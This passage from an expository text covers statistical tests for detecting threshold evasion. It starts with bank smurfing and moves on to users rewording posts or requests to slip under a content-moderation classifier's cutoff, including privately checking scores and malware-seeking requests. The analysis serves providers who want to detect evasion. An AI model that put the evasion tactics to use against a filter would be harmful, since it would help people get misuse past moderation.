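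Under the published definition, each bin includes its upper edge, so a payment exactly equal to the threshold counts as below it, although the bank's rule covers that payment. If the threshold is a round number, many innocent payments may equal it exactly and look like smurfing.

### Simulated and real transactions

Jensen and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data modelled on two kinds of transaction at the bank. Type A had 50,000 transactions and type B had 250,000, with the logarithms of the amounts drawn from a normal distribution. To add smurfing, they picked some transactions between the threshold and the top of the second bin above it, and replaced each with equal smaller payments from the bin just below the threshold. They applied the test to the bank's real transactions from 2019, both at the real thresholds and at false ones they invented to keep the real ones secret.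 The table gives ζ in percent, with the lower limit in brackets.

| Data | One bin above | Two bins above | Three bins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, simulated, no smurfing | −0.06 (−0.32) | −0.46 (−0.85) | not tested |
| A, simulated, 0.1% smurfed | 0.19 (−0.06) | −0.15 (−0.57) | not tested |
| A, simulated, 0.5% smurfed | 1.20 (0.90) | 1.05 (0.61) | not tested |
| A, real, real threshold | −0.97 (−1.25) | −3.22 (−3.61) | not tested |
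| A, real, false threshold | −0.53 (−0.76) | −1.40 (−1.72) | not tested |
| B, simulated, no smurfing | −0.02 (−0.17) | −0.02 (−0.23) | −0.05 (−0.48) |
| B, simulated, 0.1% smurfed | 0.26 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.27 (−0.10) |
| B, simulated, 0.5% smurfed | 1.25 (1.08) | 1.50 (1.29) | 1.88 (1.47) |
| B, real, real threshold | 0.12 (−0.01) | −0.27 (−0.45) | −0.46 (−0.83) |
| B, real, false threshold | −0.15 (−0.28) | 0.05 (−0.22) | 0.29 (−0.23) |

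The test detected smurfing in both data sets and with every window when 0.5 percent of transactions were smurfed. At 0.1 percent, it detected smurfing only in the larger set, with two of the three windows. Most transactions are far too small to need splitting, so the smurfed payments make up a larger share of the transactions big enough to split. In the simulated type A data, only about 7 percent of transactions lie in the range from which the smurfed payments came, so 0.5 percent of all transactions is about one in thirteen of those in range. For type B, 0.1 percent of all transactions is just under 1 percent of those in range.

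The simulations also favour the test, because the smurfs always land in the one bin below the threshold that the test leaves out, and the innocent transactions follow a perfect bell curve. Each result in the table comes from a single simulated dataset, so it doesn't show how often the test would detect smurfing.

On the real data, no estimate had a lower limit above zero, and Jensen and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of smurfing or of a leak. The closest to a positive result was an estimate of 0.12 for type B transactions with the narrowest window, which had a lower limit of −0.01. The wider windows gave negative estimates for the same transactions.

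### What the negative estimates mean

Smurfing can only make ζ positive, and without smurfing it should be close to zero. For the real type A transactions, it was −3.22 percent with the wider window. The lower limit is only 0.39 points below that, so chance explains little of the difference from zero, and nobody has a reason to enlarge a payment to trigger an alert. The most likely explanation is that the polynomial has the wrong shape inside the window and predicts too many transactions below the threshold, too few above it, or both.

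The false threshold points the same way. Customers have no reason to avoid a number that the researchers invented, yet ζ was −1.40 there.

An error of this size could hide a good deal of smurfing. In the type A simulation, smurfing 0.5 percent of transactions raised ζ by about 1.5 points. If the polynomial's error alone would give an estimate of −3.2, the same amount of smurfing would raise it to only about −1.7, and the test would still not detect it. Bootstrapping doesn't reveal this error, because every resample has the same underlying shape and the polynomial misses it in the same way each time. The null result for type A is therefore weak evidence against smurfing. The type B result is more reassuring because all its estimates are within half a point of zero, but even half a point is more than the roughly 0.3 points that smurfing 0.1 percent of transactions would add.

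Readers can't inspect the fit themselves. Jensen and colleagues published plots only of simulated data, because plots of the real transactions might help criminals.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the method's assumptions about behaviour. It is plausible that people trying to avoid an alert only move payments from above the threshold to below it, but more doubtful that those payments all stay within a bounded window around it. Someone who splits 15,000 kroner into five payments of 3,000 to stay well below a 10,000 threshold adds transactions to a bin that the analyst uses to fit the counterfactual curve. This raises the curve, so the counterfactual includes some of the smurfing it is meant to exclude. The bank also used other rules that could flag smaller payments, and it did not flag every payment above the threshold, so even a criminal who knew the threshold had less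 to gain from staying just below it.

### When the bank withdrew a threshold

Jensen and colleagues also compared payment amounts before and after the bank stopped using the type A threshold, at some point in 2020 or 2021. This comparison needed no polynomial. They used the last month under the threshold and the same month a year later. If criminals had been splitting payments to stay below the threshold, they could stop once it was gone, and the distribution of amounts should change.

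They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between the two periods in the share of transactions at or below any given amount. The p-value was 0.26, so a difference at least that large would not be unusual if nothing had changed. Two months of data also gave 0.26. Longer periods gave p-values below 0.05, but they extended back into Denmark's Covid-19 lockdown, which probably changed how people paid.

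Using real transactions as the counterfactual is much better than extrapolating a curve, but this version has little statistical power. If the 50,000 type A transactions were spread evenly over the year, one month held about 4,200. With two samples of that size, the largest difference must reach about 3 percentage points to be significant at the 5 percent level. Smurfing 0.5 percent of transactions, as in the simulation, would create a difference of only about half a point. The comparison could therefore have missed five times the simulated amount of smurfing. It also assumes that criminals who had learned the threshold would soon learn that it was gone.

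### How much depends on the assumed shape

More data would reduce the noise in these estimates but not the uncertainty about the shape of the counterfactual density, f₀. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021) use tax kinks to explain why in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*. The number of people at the kink equals the area under f₀ over an unobserved range. The same number could result from a high density and small moves or from a low density and large moves. Without some restriction on f₀, the data are compatible with any strength of response.

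They use American tax returns from married self-employed people to show how much this matters. If f₀ is a straight line across the hidden stretch, as Saez assumed, reported income changes by 0.77 percent when the share of each extra dollar that people keep changes by 1 percent. A model that uses personal characteristics to predict the hidden part gives a response of 0.55 percent. If the analyst only limits how steep f₀ can be, the response is at least 0.48 percent. By one standard formula, the best top tax rate would be 37 percent with a 0.77 percent response and 48 percent with a 0.48 percent response.

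Notches can be more informative in theory. If everyone responds perfectly, nobody chooses a value just above a notch, and the width of the empty stretch shows how far people move. A flagging cutoff is unlikely to leave such a gap, because most of the people who score just above it don't know it exists.

The estimated number of movers is just as sensitive to assumptions when the pile-up is spread out. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, used American tax returns from families with at least two children. Under the straight-line assumption, 0.5 percent of them bunched at the kink. Goff then allowed people to miss the kink by up to 1,500 dollars and replaced the straight line with a weaker condition that rules out sudden spikes and collapses in the density. The share could then be anywhere from 0 to 3.7 percent, the upper limit being everyone whose income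 was within 1,500 dollars of the kink. The average response was still bounded between 0.10 and 0.24.

Goff objects to polynomials because points far from the window can determine the curve inside it, which may explain what went wrong with the type A transactions. Goff also tested the weaker condition on distributions from 27 published bunching studies. The test rejected it for the logarithm of the variable in 12 of them, although many of the departures were small. It also rejected a seventh-degree polynomial in the same 12. Incomes and wealth mostly satisfied the condition, while house prices and charitable gifts did not. Nobody has shown which of these two groups classifier scores resemble.

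Rosenman and Rajkumar (2019), in *Optimized Partial Identification Bounds for Regression Discontinuity Designs with Manipulation*, go further and estimate the number of honest units at each score. They take the smaller of the actual count and the fitted counterfactual count. In the example of the 10,000 posts, this gives 57 honest posts in the bar just below the cutoff and 34 in the bar just above. The method requires that everyone who manipulates moves in the same direction and that the logarithm of the counterfactual density never curves upwards. Without a condition of this kind, a bump below the cutoff could be part of the natural distribution.

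The usual confidence interval is also unreliable when there are few bunchers. Huang shows that it can shrink to a single point at zero when a sample contains no bunchers, even if some people do respond to the cutoff. If samples contain two bunchers on average, about 13 percent of them contain none, so a 95 percent interval contains the true value at most 87 percent of the time. A service with a high cutoff and little traffic near it could easily be in this position. Huang's alternative uses exact probabilities for the counts and adds an allowance for the unknown shape of the distribution. Its intervals remain valid with very few bunchers but can be very wide.

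### From a density jump to a share of manipulators

Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2020), in *Bounds on treatment effects in regression discontinuity designs*, avoid fitting a curve across a window. They imagine two kinds of unit. Ordinary units have a density with no step at the cutoff, while manipulators always end up on the favourable side. In their setting that side is above the cutoff, and the share of manipulators among the units just above it is

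τ = 1 − f− / f+.

For a flag the favourable side is below, so the densities change places:

τ = 1 − f+ / f−.

All units just above the flagging cutoff are ordinary, so f+ is the density of ordinary units there. That density is continuous at the cutoff, so it is the same just below, and any excess in f− must come from manipulators. Their share of the units just below the cutoff is τ = 1 − f+/f− = 1 − e^θ, where θ is the log density jump. With the previous section's example densities of 0.60 below the cutoff and 0.50 above it, τ is 1 − 0.50/0.60, or about 17 percent.

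This share includes everyone who would have made sure to stay below the cutoff, whether or not they had to do anything, so it is larger than the share that moved. For the 10,000 posts, the two bars next to the cutoff give τ = 1 − 34/77, or 56 percent, which is 43 of the 77 posts, but only 20 posts moved. Those 20 came from the 54 posts that would have scored just above the cutoff and had authors who were willing to reword them. If users whose 57 posts were already below were equally willing, they add another 21, for a total of 41. The slope of the density accounts for the remaining two. A provider needs the 20 to count the posts that escaped the flag, and something closer to the 43 to estimate how many of its users near the cutoff are watching it.

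The formula relies on every manipulator avoiding a flag. People who reword a post and are flagged anyway add to f+, and the formula counts them as ordinary, so the estimate of τ is too low. Such failed attempts should be common among people who have only partial control of their score.

Gerard and colleagues use τ to bound a treatment's effect when there is manipulation. Suppose a service wants to know how a flag changes the number of posts a person writes in the following month. τ gives the share of manipulators in the group just below the cutoff, but not which people they are. The analyst therefore estimates the effect twice, first removing that share from the top of the group, as if the manipulators were the most active posters, and then removing it from the bottom instead. The true effect for ordinary users lies between the two results. Gerard and colleagues recommend doing this even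 when a density test finds nothing, because the test may lack power. When they applied the method to Brazilian unemployment insurance, manipulation was substantial, but the bounds still showed that taking up the insurance lengthened the time people spent on it by at least 35 days.

### From amounts of money to classifier scores

A provider's situation resembles the bank's in some ways. The provider can keep its cutoff secret and still worry about a leak, hardly anyone wants to be on the wrong side of the cutoff, and most people near it are innocent and unaware of it. The main difference is that a bank customer can choose to pay exactly 9,900 kroner, while a user can't directly set a score of 0.79.

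Even in the tax data, bunching depends on how much control people have over the income they report. Goff notes that Saez's sample shows no visible bunching among people who earn only wages, whereas the self-employed, who have more control, do bunch. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) models the extreme case, in which firms know the audit cutoff and choose what profit to report, and the more profitable firms all report exactly the cutoff. Someone who rewords a message will usually miss the cutoff by an unpredictable amount, so the analyst needs a wide window, which makes the estimate depend more on the assumed shape of the distribution.

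Scores also lack the bell-curve shape that the bank's transactions had on a logarithmic scale. An analyst could convert each score s to log-odds, ln[s/(1 − s)], which have no upper limit, but the log-odds may not follow a bell curve either. With a cutoff of 0.80 and bins as wide as those used for the bank, the bin below the cutoff would run from 0.67 to 0.80, and the two bins above it would reach 0.94. The analyst would then have only the few posts that scored above 0.94 to fit the curve on that side.

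The excess and the shortage that make up ζ also mean something different for posts than for payments. A launderer still has to move the rest of the money, so a missing large payment should reappear as smaller ones. A user who fears a flag may give up on the post. If 20 users did this in the example, there would be a shortage of 20 posts above the cutoff and no excess below it, and ζ would be about 0.2 percent even though nobody had evaded anything. A provider should therefore report the excess and the shortage separately. An excess below the cutoff would not prove that the cutoff had leaked, because users can also produce an excess by trial and error.

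## What users who adapt do to the distribution of scores

Whether users who adapt leave a step in the distribution at the cutoff depends mainly on how precisely they can control their scores. Computer scientists study such adaptation under the name strategic classification, and in their basic model users have exact control.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with two players. The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant may then change an input before submitting it, but every change has a cost. In one example, a school admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, so parents buy an attic full of books that nobody will read. In another, a spammer could make a message look more innocent by deleting its link, but the message would then no longer serve its purpose.

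### Exact control leaves a spike and a gap

Take a post that would score x without any rewording, and a service that flags scores at or above c. Let b be the benefit to the author of avoiding the flag, and k the cost of lowering the score by one unit. An author whose x is already below c has no reason to change anything. An author above c can escape by moving to just below c, and going further costs more but brings no extra benefit. The author therefore moves if the cost is less than the benefit:

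k(x − c) < b, or equivalently x < c + b/k.

Everyone between the cutoff c and c + b/k moves to a point just below c, and everyone above c + b/k stays put. The histogram then has a gap of width b/k above the cutoff and a spike below it. Hardt and colleagues use the same rule, but they count acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so their Contestant moves whenever the cost is less than 2.

Suppose an author needs one minute of rewording to lower a score by 0.01, and avoiding a flag is worth five minutes. The gap is then 0.05 wide. In the invented set of 10,000 posts, about 129 score between 0.80 and 0.85 before anyone rewords, and all of them would end up in the spike. If the time needed instead grows with the square of the reduction, the gap is √(b/k) wide. With the first 0.01 still taking a minute, five minutes would lower a score by only about 0.022.

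*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that the step remains even when authors differ in how much they mind a flag and how easily they write, because these differences affect who moves but not where they move to. An author at 0.801 needs to lower the score so little that anyone who minds a flag at all will do it, so the only posts left just above the cutoff belong to people who don't adapt. If 10 percent of authors near the cutoff adapt with exact control, the density just above it falls by 10 percent and the density below it rises, so the log density jump θ is at most ln 0.9, or about −0.11.

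Real score distributions often lack the sharp discontinuities that the standard model predicts. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American credit scores from 2003, which run from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly required 620 for their better loans, yet the distribution looks continuous there. Restaurant ratings on the review site Yelp also show no significant jump where the site rounds them up to the next half star, although restaurants gain customers from the extra half star and some post fake reviews. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that change what they predict, also notes that such discontinuities often don't describe real responses.

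The credit scores are weak evidence on their own, since lenders used different cutoffs and also looked at other information. New York's high school exit exams are better evidence. Until 2012, teachers raised some students' marks over the cutoffs while grading, and the distribution of marks jumped there. Grading reforms largely ended this practice, and the jumps disappeared. Students still had an incentive to pass and could still study, but studying gave them only partial control over their marks.

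### Partial control leaves a bulge

An author with partial control chooses a score to aim for and then misses it by some amount. Write A for the aimed score, ε for the error and S for the score that the classifier gives:

S = A + ε.

Suppose the error doesn't depend on A and has a continuous density g. The density of S at any score s is then the average of g(s − A) over all authors. Because g has no jump, an author with a given aim is almost equally likely to score 0.799 or 0.801. This is true for every author and so for the average, which means the density of S is continuous at the cutoff even if every author adapts and they all aim for the same score.

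For example, suppose 100 users aim for a score of 0.75, which is 0.05 below the cutoff, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05. The cutoff is one standard deviation above their aim, so about 84 of them escape the flag. Their scores cluster around 0.75, with about 16 between 0.74 and 0.76, 12 between 0.78 and 0.80, and 8 between 0.80 and 0.82. The density falls steeply through the cutoff but doesn't jump there, so the true θ is zero.

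Partial control also changes who adapts. An author who aims a distance m below the cutoff, with errors of standard deviation σ, should aim lower as long as

(b/σ) φ(m/σ) > k,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The left side is the value of the extra chance of escaping, and the right side is the cost. With σ at 0.05, lowering the aim by 0.01 raises the chance of escaping by at most 8 percentage points. To an author who would spend five minutes to avoid a flag, that is worth 24 seconds, and it costs a minute, so this author never rewords. Aiming for 0.75 is the best choice for someone who would spend about 21 minutes. Such an author rewords any post whose average score would otherwise lie between 0.75 and about 0.92. That range includes posts that would probably have passed anyway, and the decision to reword doesn't change abruptly at 0.80.

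The size of the errors matters in practice because every smoothing test uses data from a window, not a single point. If the 100 authors aimed for 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.005, about 95 would land between 0.78 and 0.80 and only about 2 above the cutoff. The density would still be continuous, but in a test with a bandwidth of 0.05 the steep drop would look like a discontinuity. Partial control therefore hides adaptation from such a test only if the errors are not tiny compared with the bandwidth.

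Jagadeesan and colleagues object to adding errors to people's responses, because some people would then put more effort into changing than the reward is worth to them. The objection has less force for a text classifier, because the user's effort goes into rewriting the text, and the unpredictable part comes afterwards, when the model scores the new text.

Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, go further and let people choose only how to behave. In their basic model, a person either complies with a rule or doesn't, and the score is then a random draw from a smooth distribution that depends on the choice. A person complies if the cost is at most

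r × (chance of passing after complying − chance of passing otherwise),

where r is the difference in value between passing and failing. If 95 percent of compliant posts pass and 40 percent of the others do, people comply when it costs them no more than 55 percent of r. A provider that moves its cutoff changes these percentages, and with them the number of people who comply. The whole distribution of scores may shift a long way as a result. But it is always a mixture of two smooth distributions, so it never has a step.

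### Which attempts the provider keeps

A density can have a step at the cutoff even when people have no precise control over their final score, if they decide whether to change their score according to the side on which it first fell. Ishihara and Sawada (2020) show this in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* and call it precise selection. The common summary that a density is continuous unless people have exact control is therefore not quite right. Cerqueti and Ventura give a version of this summary when they write that without perfect manipulation, chance puts roughly the same number of units on either side.

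Ishihara and Sawada give the example of an exam that students may retake if they fail. Students can't choose their mark on the second attempt, but the new mark replaces the failing one in the records, while passing marks stay. The records therefore have too few marks just below the pass mark. Christopher Jepsen and co-authors documented a jump of this kind in 2016. In Ishihara and Sawada's terms, precise control adds a bunch on the better side of the cutoff and precise selection cuts a notch on the worse side. Random error in the final score smooths away the bunch but leaves the notch.

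For a flagging system, the result of the test therefore depends on which attempts the provider keeps. Suppose the bars in the invented histogram keep shrinking by three posts each up to a score of 1, so that 405 of the 10,000 posts score at least 0.80. Suppose also that one in five of the people who wrote these posts, 81 in all, will reword their post to avoid a flag. Each rewording gives a new score that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.90, whatever the old score was. The table shows the two bars next to the cutoff, each 0.02 wide, and the value of θ at the cutoff.

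| What authors do and what the provider keeps | Bar below | Bar above | θ | Posts that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rewords | 57 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Authors reword once after a flag; provider keeps every attempt | 61 | 58 | 0 | 61 |
| Authors reword once after a flag; provider keeps only the latest version | 61 | 47 | −0.21 | 61 |
| Authors check scores privately and send only what passes | 62 | 43 | −0.32 | 81 |

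The middle two rows describe the same behaviour, and the same 61 posts escape in both. If the provider keeps every attempt, the data still include all the first scores, and the new scores are spread smoothly across the cutoff, so there is no step. If each new version overwrites the old one, a fifth of the posts above the cutoff go missing, and the step appears.

Private checking produces the largest step because failed drafts never reach the provider. Users who test drafts on a public copy of the model can't choose a draft's score, but they can choose which draft to send, so they control exactly which side of the cutoff the post lands on. A provider is therefore more likely to see a step if people can look up its scores or decisions elsewhere than if users must make all their attempts where the provider can see them.

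This holds even if the new scores depend on the old ones. If rewording changes a score by a random amount with a continuous density, the second attempts have a continuous density too, and so do all later ones. Stopping at the first version that passes doesn't change this, because it only determines whether there is another attempt, but it does affect the shape of the bulge. Suppose a persistent author starts well above the cutoff and makes small edits, each of which lowers the score by between 0 and 0.02. The author will leave about two failed attempts between 0.80 and 0.82 and one success between 0.78 and 0.80. In a log of every attempt, the bulge would then be mostly above the cutoff, while an analyst would look for it below.

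A provider can therefore run the test twice on its own log, once on all attempts and once on only the latest versions. If a step appears only among the latest versions, people are probably rewording after a flag. If it also appears among all attempts, some people may be learning their scores before they post.

Precise selection also spoils comparisons of people just above and just below the cutoff. Ishihara and Sawada point out that this happens even if a random group of those who failed an exam gets the chance to retake it. A student who reaches the pass mark on a second attempt may have started far below it, and so may differ from one who got the same mark the first time. Similarly, a post that scores 0.79 after rewording may have started at 0.95.

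### Authors who aim at the wrong place

The users in all these examples know where the cutoff is. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, consider people who have only a belief about which classifier they face. Each person makes the change that, according to that belief, gives the best chance of passing after subtracting a penalty for the effort involved.

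Suppose the earlier author, who has exact control and would work for five minutes to avoid a flag, thinks the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.82. Each 0.01 reduction in the score within that range raises the believed chance of passing by 25 percentage points. The author would work up to 75 seconds for that gain, and it takes only 60, so the author lowers the score all the way to 0.78. If everyone shares this belief, all posts between 0.78 and about 0.83 move to 0.78, leaving a spike there and an empty stretch above it. A density test at the real cutoff of 0.80 would find no step, however many people adapted, because the posts on both sides of it have moved.

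A wider range of possible cutoffs can stop people from adapting at all. If the author of a post thinks the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, lowering the score by 0.01 raises the chance of avoiding a flag by only 5 percentage points. That is worth 15 seconds of the author's time, and the edit would take longer, so the author leaves the post alone.

People may also disagree about the cutoff. In the model that Jagadeesan and colleagues prefer, each person sees the true cutoff plus a personal error drawn from a bell curve, and responds perfectly to that value. They prove that the resulting density is continuous, because the spike and the gap are in a slightly different place for each person. As the errors shrink towards zero, the distribution approaches the spike and gap of exact control. Some people reword their posts and are still flagged. For example, an author whose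 post would score 0.86, and who is willing to lower it by at most 0.05, rewords only if the cutoff seems to be above 0.81, and the reworded post still scores above the real cutoff.

Other users lower their scores much further than they need to. Rewriting one sentence could take a post from 0.81 to 0.30, far outside any window an analyst would use. If all 81 authors in the table overshot like this after a flag, and the provider kept only the latest versions, the bar below the cutoff would stay at 57 and the bar above would fall to 43. The missing posts would account for the whole step, and θ would be ln 0.8, or −0.22. But if people overshoot out of general caution, before any flag, the density falls about equally on both sides of the cutoff and no step appears.

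### How precisely people steer

Experiments suggest that people adjust their behaviour imprecisely even when they know the rule. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite a field experiment in Kenya by Daniel Björkegren and co-authors, who built an app that imitated those used to grant small loans by phone. Participants earned a reward if the app predicted that they had a high income. When they could see how much each kind of behaviour counted, they tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Without this information, many did not change it in the right direction.

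Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, gave 100 Americans a simpler task. Participants divided ten hours between parts of a relative's college application, such as the résumé and the cover letter, to get the best score from an AI system. A bar chart accurately showed how much each part counted. Each extra hour on the same part eventually brought less improvement, and there was a best way to divide the time.

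When the parts counted about equally, 35 of 52 participants found a best answer. When they counted unequally, only 6 of 48 did, and with four unequal parts, only 1 of 24 did. Participants in that last group gave the most important part about four hours too few on average, and 18 of them spent time on the least important part, which should have received none. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute most of these mistakes to a tendency to underrate large weights and overrate small ones. In their model, this makes some people stop short of the cutoff and others go well past it. Some also do nothing because they wrongly believe that they already pass or that they can't.

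The task had no cutoff, so it measured how well people can raise a score, not whether they would bunch. Each participant also had only one try. A neural network that scores text has no short list of weights to display, so an author who must guess how to reword a post probably has even less control than these participants. But someone who can try repeatedly and see the score of every draft doesn't need to understand the classifier. The experiments therefore support the model of partial control for people who post without checking a score, but provide little evidence about people who can check first.

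### When opposite movements cancel

McCrary's condition for an informative test was that people move their scores in only one direction. Ishihara and Sawada replace it with what they call a one-sided restriction. For a flag, it has two parts:

- Anyone who controls the final score precisely uses that control to land below the cutoff, never above it.
- Anyone who reacts precisely to the side on which a first score fell does so only if it fell at or above the cutoff.

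Under this restriction, and if the scores would have had no step without manipulation, every bunch adds to the density below the cutoff and every notch reduces the density above it. These effects cannot cancel each other, so Ishihara and Sawada can prove that the density is continuous if and only if nobody manipulates precisely. The result holds whichever direction people with partial control move.

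One condition can hold without the other. In one of their counterexamples, an exam has an official pass mark and, a little below it, a hidden mark under which students face a penalty. Some weak students push their marks just over the pass mark. Others want to fail so that they can retake the exam, but push their marks just over the hidden mark to avoid the penalty. Both groups move their marks upwards, as McCrary's condition requires, but the extra marks on the two sides of the pass mark can balance and leave no step in the distribution there.

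A service with two cutoffs could have the same problem. Suppose it sends posts to a reviewer at 0.80 and deletes them at 0.82. Users who want to avoid review lower their scores below 0.80, while those who want to avoid only deletion lower theirs to between 0.80 and 0.82. The second group fills the notch that the first left just above 0.80, so an analyst who tested only at 0.80 could miss both groups.

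Resending can also hide a step. An unchanged post normally gets the same score again, so each time someone resends a flagged post, a log of every attempt gains another entry above the cutoff. In the last row of the table, private checking left 62 posts in the bar below the cutoff and 43 in the bar above. If 37 percent of the authors still above the cutoff resent their posts once, the upper bar would rise to 59 and the step would be gone. Counting each text once per author would restore the step.

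Even when the restriction holds and the sample is large enough that chance matters little, a θ of zero rules out only precise manipulation. A researcher can still compare people on either side of the cutoff, because partial control leaves them comparable. The result offers much less reassurance to a provider that wants to know how much misuse escapes. Of the 100 authors who aimed for 0.75, 84 avoided a flag, and the density had no step.

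### Gaming, improvement and false flags

Even when a step appears, the people who moved may have done nothing wrong. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming, which changes the classifier's prediction but not the true label (the fact the classifier is trying to predict), from improvement, which changes both. They measure improvement as the average true label after people adapt minus the average before.

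Let a post's true label be 1 if it follows the rules and 0 if it breaks them. Suppose that, in a set of 10,000 posts, 20 users each reword one post to get below the cutoff, and 12 of those posts originally broke the rules. If 7 of the 12 users remove the offending content, the average label rises by 7/10,000. If all 12 only disguise it, the average doesn't change. The scores could be identical in both cases, and the histogram, density test and bunching estimate would then be identical too.

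Knowing which words the classifier relies on doesn't show whether users are improving or gaming it either. Miller and colleagues give the example of an employer that favours programmers who contribute to public software projects. Applicants who contribute more to get hired will improve if contributing makes people better programmers, but they are gaming the employer if good programmers merely happen to contribute more. The employer would see the same correlation between contributing and skill in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that finding a classifier that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. They also show that a classifier that relies only on symptoms can encourage improvement if changing the cause along with the symptom is easier than changing the symptom alone. For example, a filter that reacts only to abusive words might make people less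 abusive if they find it easier to drop an insult than to disguise it.

The other 8 authors in the example broke no rules. The classifier would have flagged them by mistake, as commercial services do with some posts that argue against hate speech. Their rewording changes the score but leaves the true label at 1, so it counts as gaming under the formal definition, even though it is harmless and corrects the service's error. If a provider treated everyone just below its cutoff as an evader, it would punish these authors after its classifier's error had already led them to reword acceptable posts.

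*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) treats bunching at the cutoff as a good outcome. It models users who exaggerate their posts to follow a harmful trend. A user whose exaggerated post would cross the cutoff, but whose original opinion would not, tones the post down until it just passes. A user whose original opinion is already over the cutoff either moves to it or posts the opinion unchanged, depending on how burdensome the change is. Ahmadi and colleagues regard moving to the cutoff as beneficial in both cases. They recommend a cutoff that leaves a large share of content close to it, so a provider that followed their advice would hope to see bunching.

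If the classifier is calibrated, about 81 percent of posts that score between 0.80 and 0.82 break the rules, so about 10 of the 54 in the original histogram would be innocent. If 20 of the 54 moved below the cutoff, at least 10 of those 20 must have been violations before they were reworded. Someone would have to read the new versions to find out whether they still break the rules.

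## How much sorting a density test can miss

Even when users leave a step at the cutoff, a density test can miss it if too few posts score nearby. A test's power is the probability that it detects a step of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80 percent power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a real step of that size.

### How many posts the test needs

McCrary simulated false alarms but not power. The required sample can still be worked out from the formula for the standard error. Suppose that N units lie within the bandwidth on each side of the cutoff and that the step is small. The standard error of θ, the log density jump, is then

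√(24/5 × 2/N) = √(9.6/N).

For the estimate to pass the usual limit of 1.96 standard errors 80 percent of the time, the true θ must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.80 in total. Solving for N gives

N = 2.80² × 9.6/θ² ≈ 75/θ².

A step of 10 percent therefore requires about 7,500 units on each side, and a step of 1 percent requires about 750,000.

A provider will care more about how many posts moved than about θ. Suppose a share p of the posts in the window above the cutoff moves below it, and that these posts come evenly from the upper window and land evenly in the lower one. The density above is then 1 − p times what it was, and the density below is 1 + p times what it was, so

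θ = ln[(1 − p)/(1 + p)] ≈ −2p.

The table applies this to the invented posts from earlier sections, where about 139 of every 10,000 lie within 0.05 of the cutoff on each side. Each row gives the sample size needed for 80 percent power.

| Share that moves (p) | θ | Posts needed on each side | Total posts needed | Posts that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.41 | 460 | 33,000 | 90 |
| 5% | −0.10 | 7,500 | 540,000 | 380 |
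| 1% | −0.02 | 190,000 | 14 million | 1,900 |
| 0.5% | −0.01 | 750,000 | 54 million | 3,800 |
| 0.1% | −0.002 | 19 million | 1.4 billion | 19,000 |

On a larger service, the test can detect evasion in a smaller share of posts, but the number of evasions it can miss still grows, roughly with the square root of traffic. With 54 million posts, the test would miss 3,800 evasions one time in five.

Real traffic is probably less favourable to the test. About 4 percent of the invented posts score 0.80 or more, whereas annotators found something objectionable in only 3.4 percent of OpenAI's random samples, across all categories. Many posts near a cutoff also come from people who aren't trying to evade anything. Suppose that 2 percent of the requests just above the cutoff come from people who want help writing malware, and that half of them reword their requests to get below it. Half of the people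 the service most wants to stop then escape, but p is only 1 percent, and the service needs 14 million requests to have a good chance of detecting the evasion.

These figures depend on how far people move. If 20 of the 10,000 invented posts move and are spread evenly over 0.05 on each side of the cutoff, the test detects them only about one time in five. In the earlier example, where the same 20 posts stayed within 0.02 of the cutoff, the estimate was on average 3.2 standard errors from zero and the power was about 90 percent. If people overshoot and land far below the cutoff, only the shortage above it remains, so θ is about −p instead of −2p and the test needs four times as many posts.

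Duplicates also increase the number of posts the test needs. If each account near the cutoff sends ten almost identical posts, the service needs about ten times as many posts to get the same statistical power.

### Showing that a step is small

A non-significant result doesn't rule out a step. McCrary's test on the House elections, for example, had a wide confidence interval and had 80 percent power only against steps of at least 0.30 in θ, which corresponds to a density about 35 percent higher on one side of the cutoff than on the other.

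Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, objects that researchers treat statistically insignificant results as evidence that nobody manipulated the running variable. Researchers usually want to show that there was no manipulation, and the standard test assumes there was none unless the data show otherwise, so imprecise data help them. A researcher can make a significant jump insignificant by discarding data or narrowing the bandwidth. Similarly, a provider that wanted to report no significant evasion could test a single quiet week.

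An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the step is too large to ignore, and the data must show that it is not. Hartman (2020), in *Equivalence Testing for Regression Discontinuity Designs*, developed a version for density tests, and Fitzgerald adapted it to McCrary's θ. The analyst first chooses ε, the largest ratio between the two densities that would be too small to matter. The aim is to show that

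−ln ε < θ < ln ε.

This takes two one-sided tests, one against each limit. At the 5 percent level, the estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors inside both limits, so the whole 90 percent confidence interval must lie between them. For the House elections, that interval runs from −0.24 to 0.12. The elections pass if ε is 1.5 but fail if it is 1.2, because −0.24 is below the lower limit of −ln 1.2, or about −0.18.

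Passing an equivalence test with a strict limit takes a lot of data. If there is no step in the density, the test has 80 percent power when N, the number of units on each side of the cutoff, is about 82/(ln ε)². That is 500 units for an ε of 1.5, about 9,000 for 1.1 and 830,000 for 1.01.

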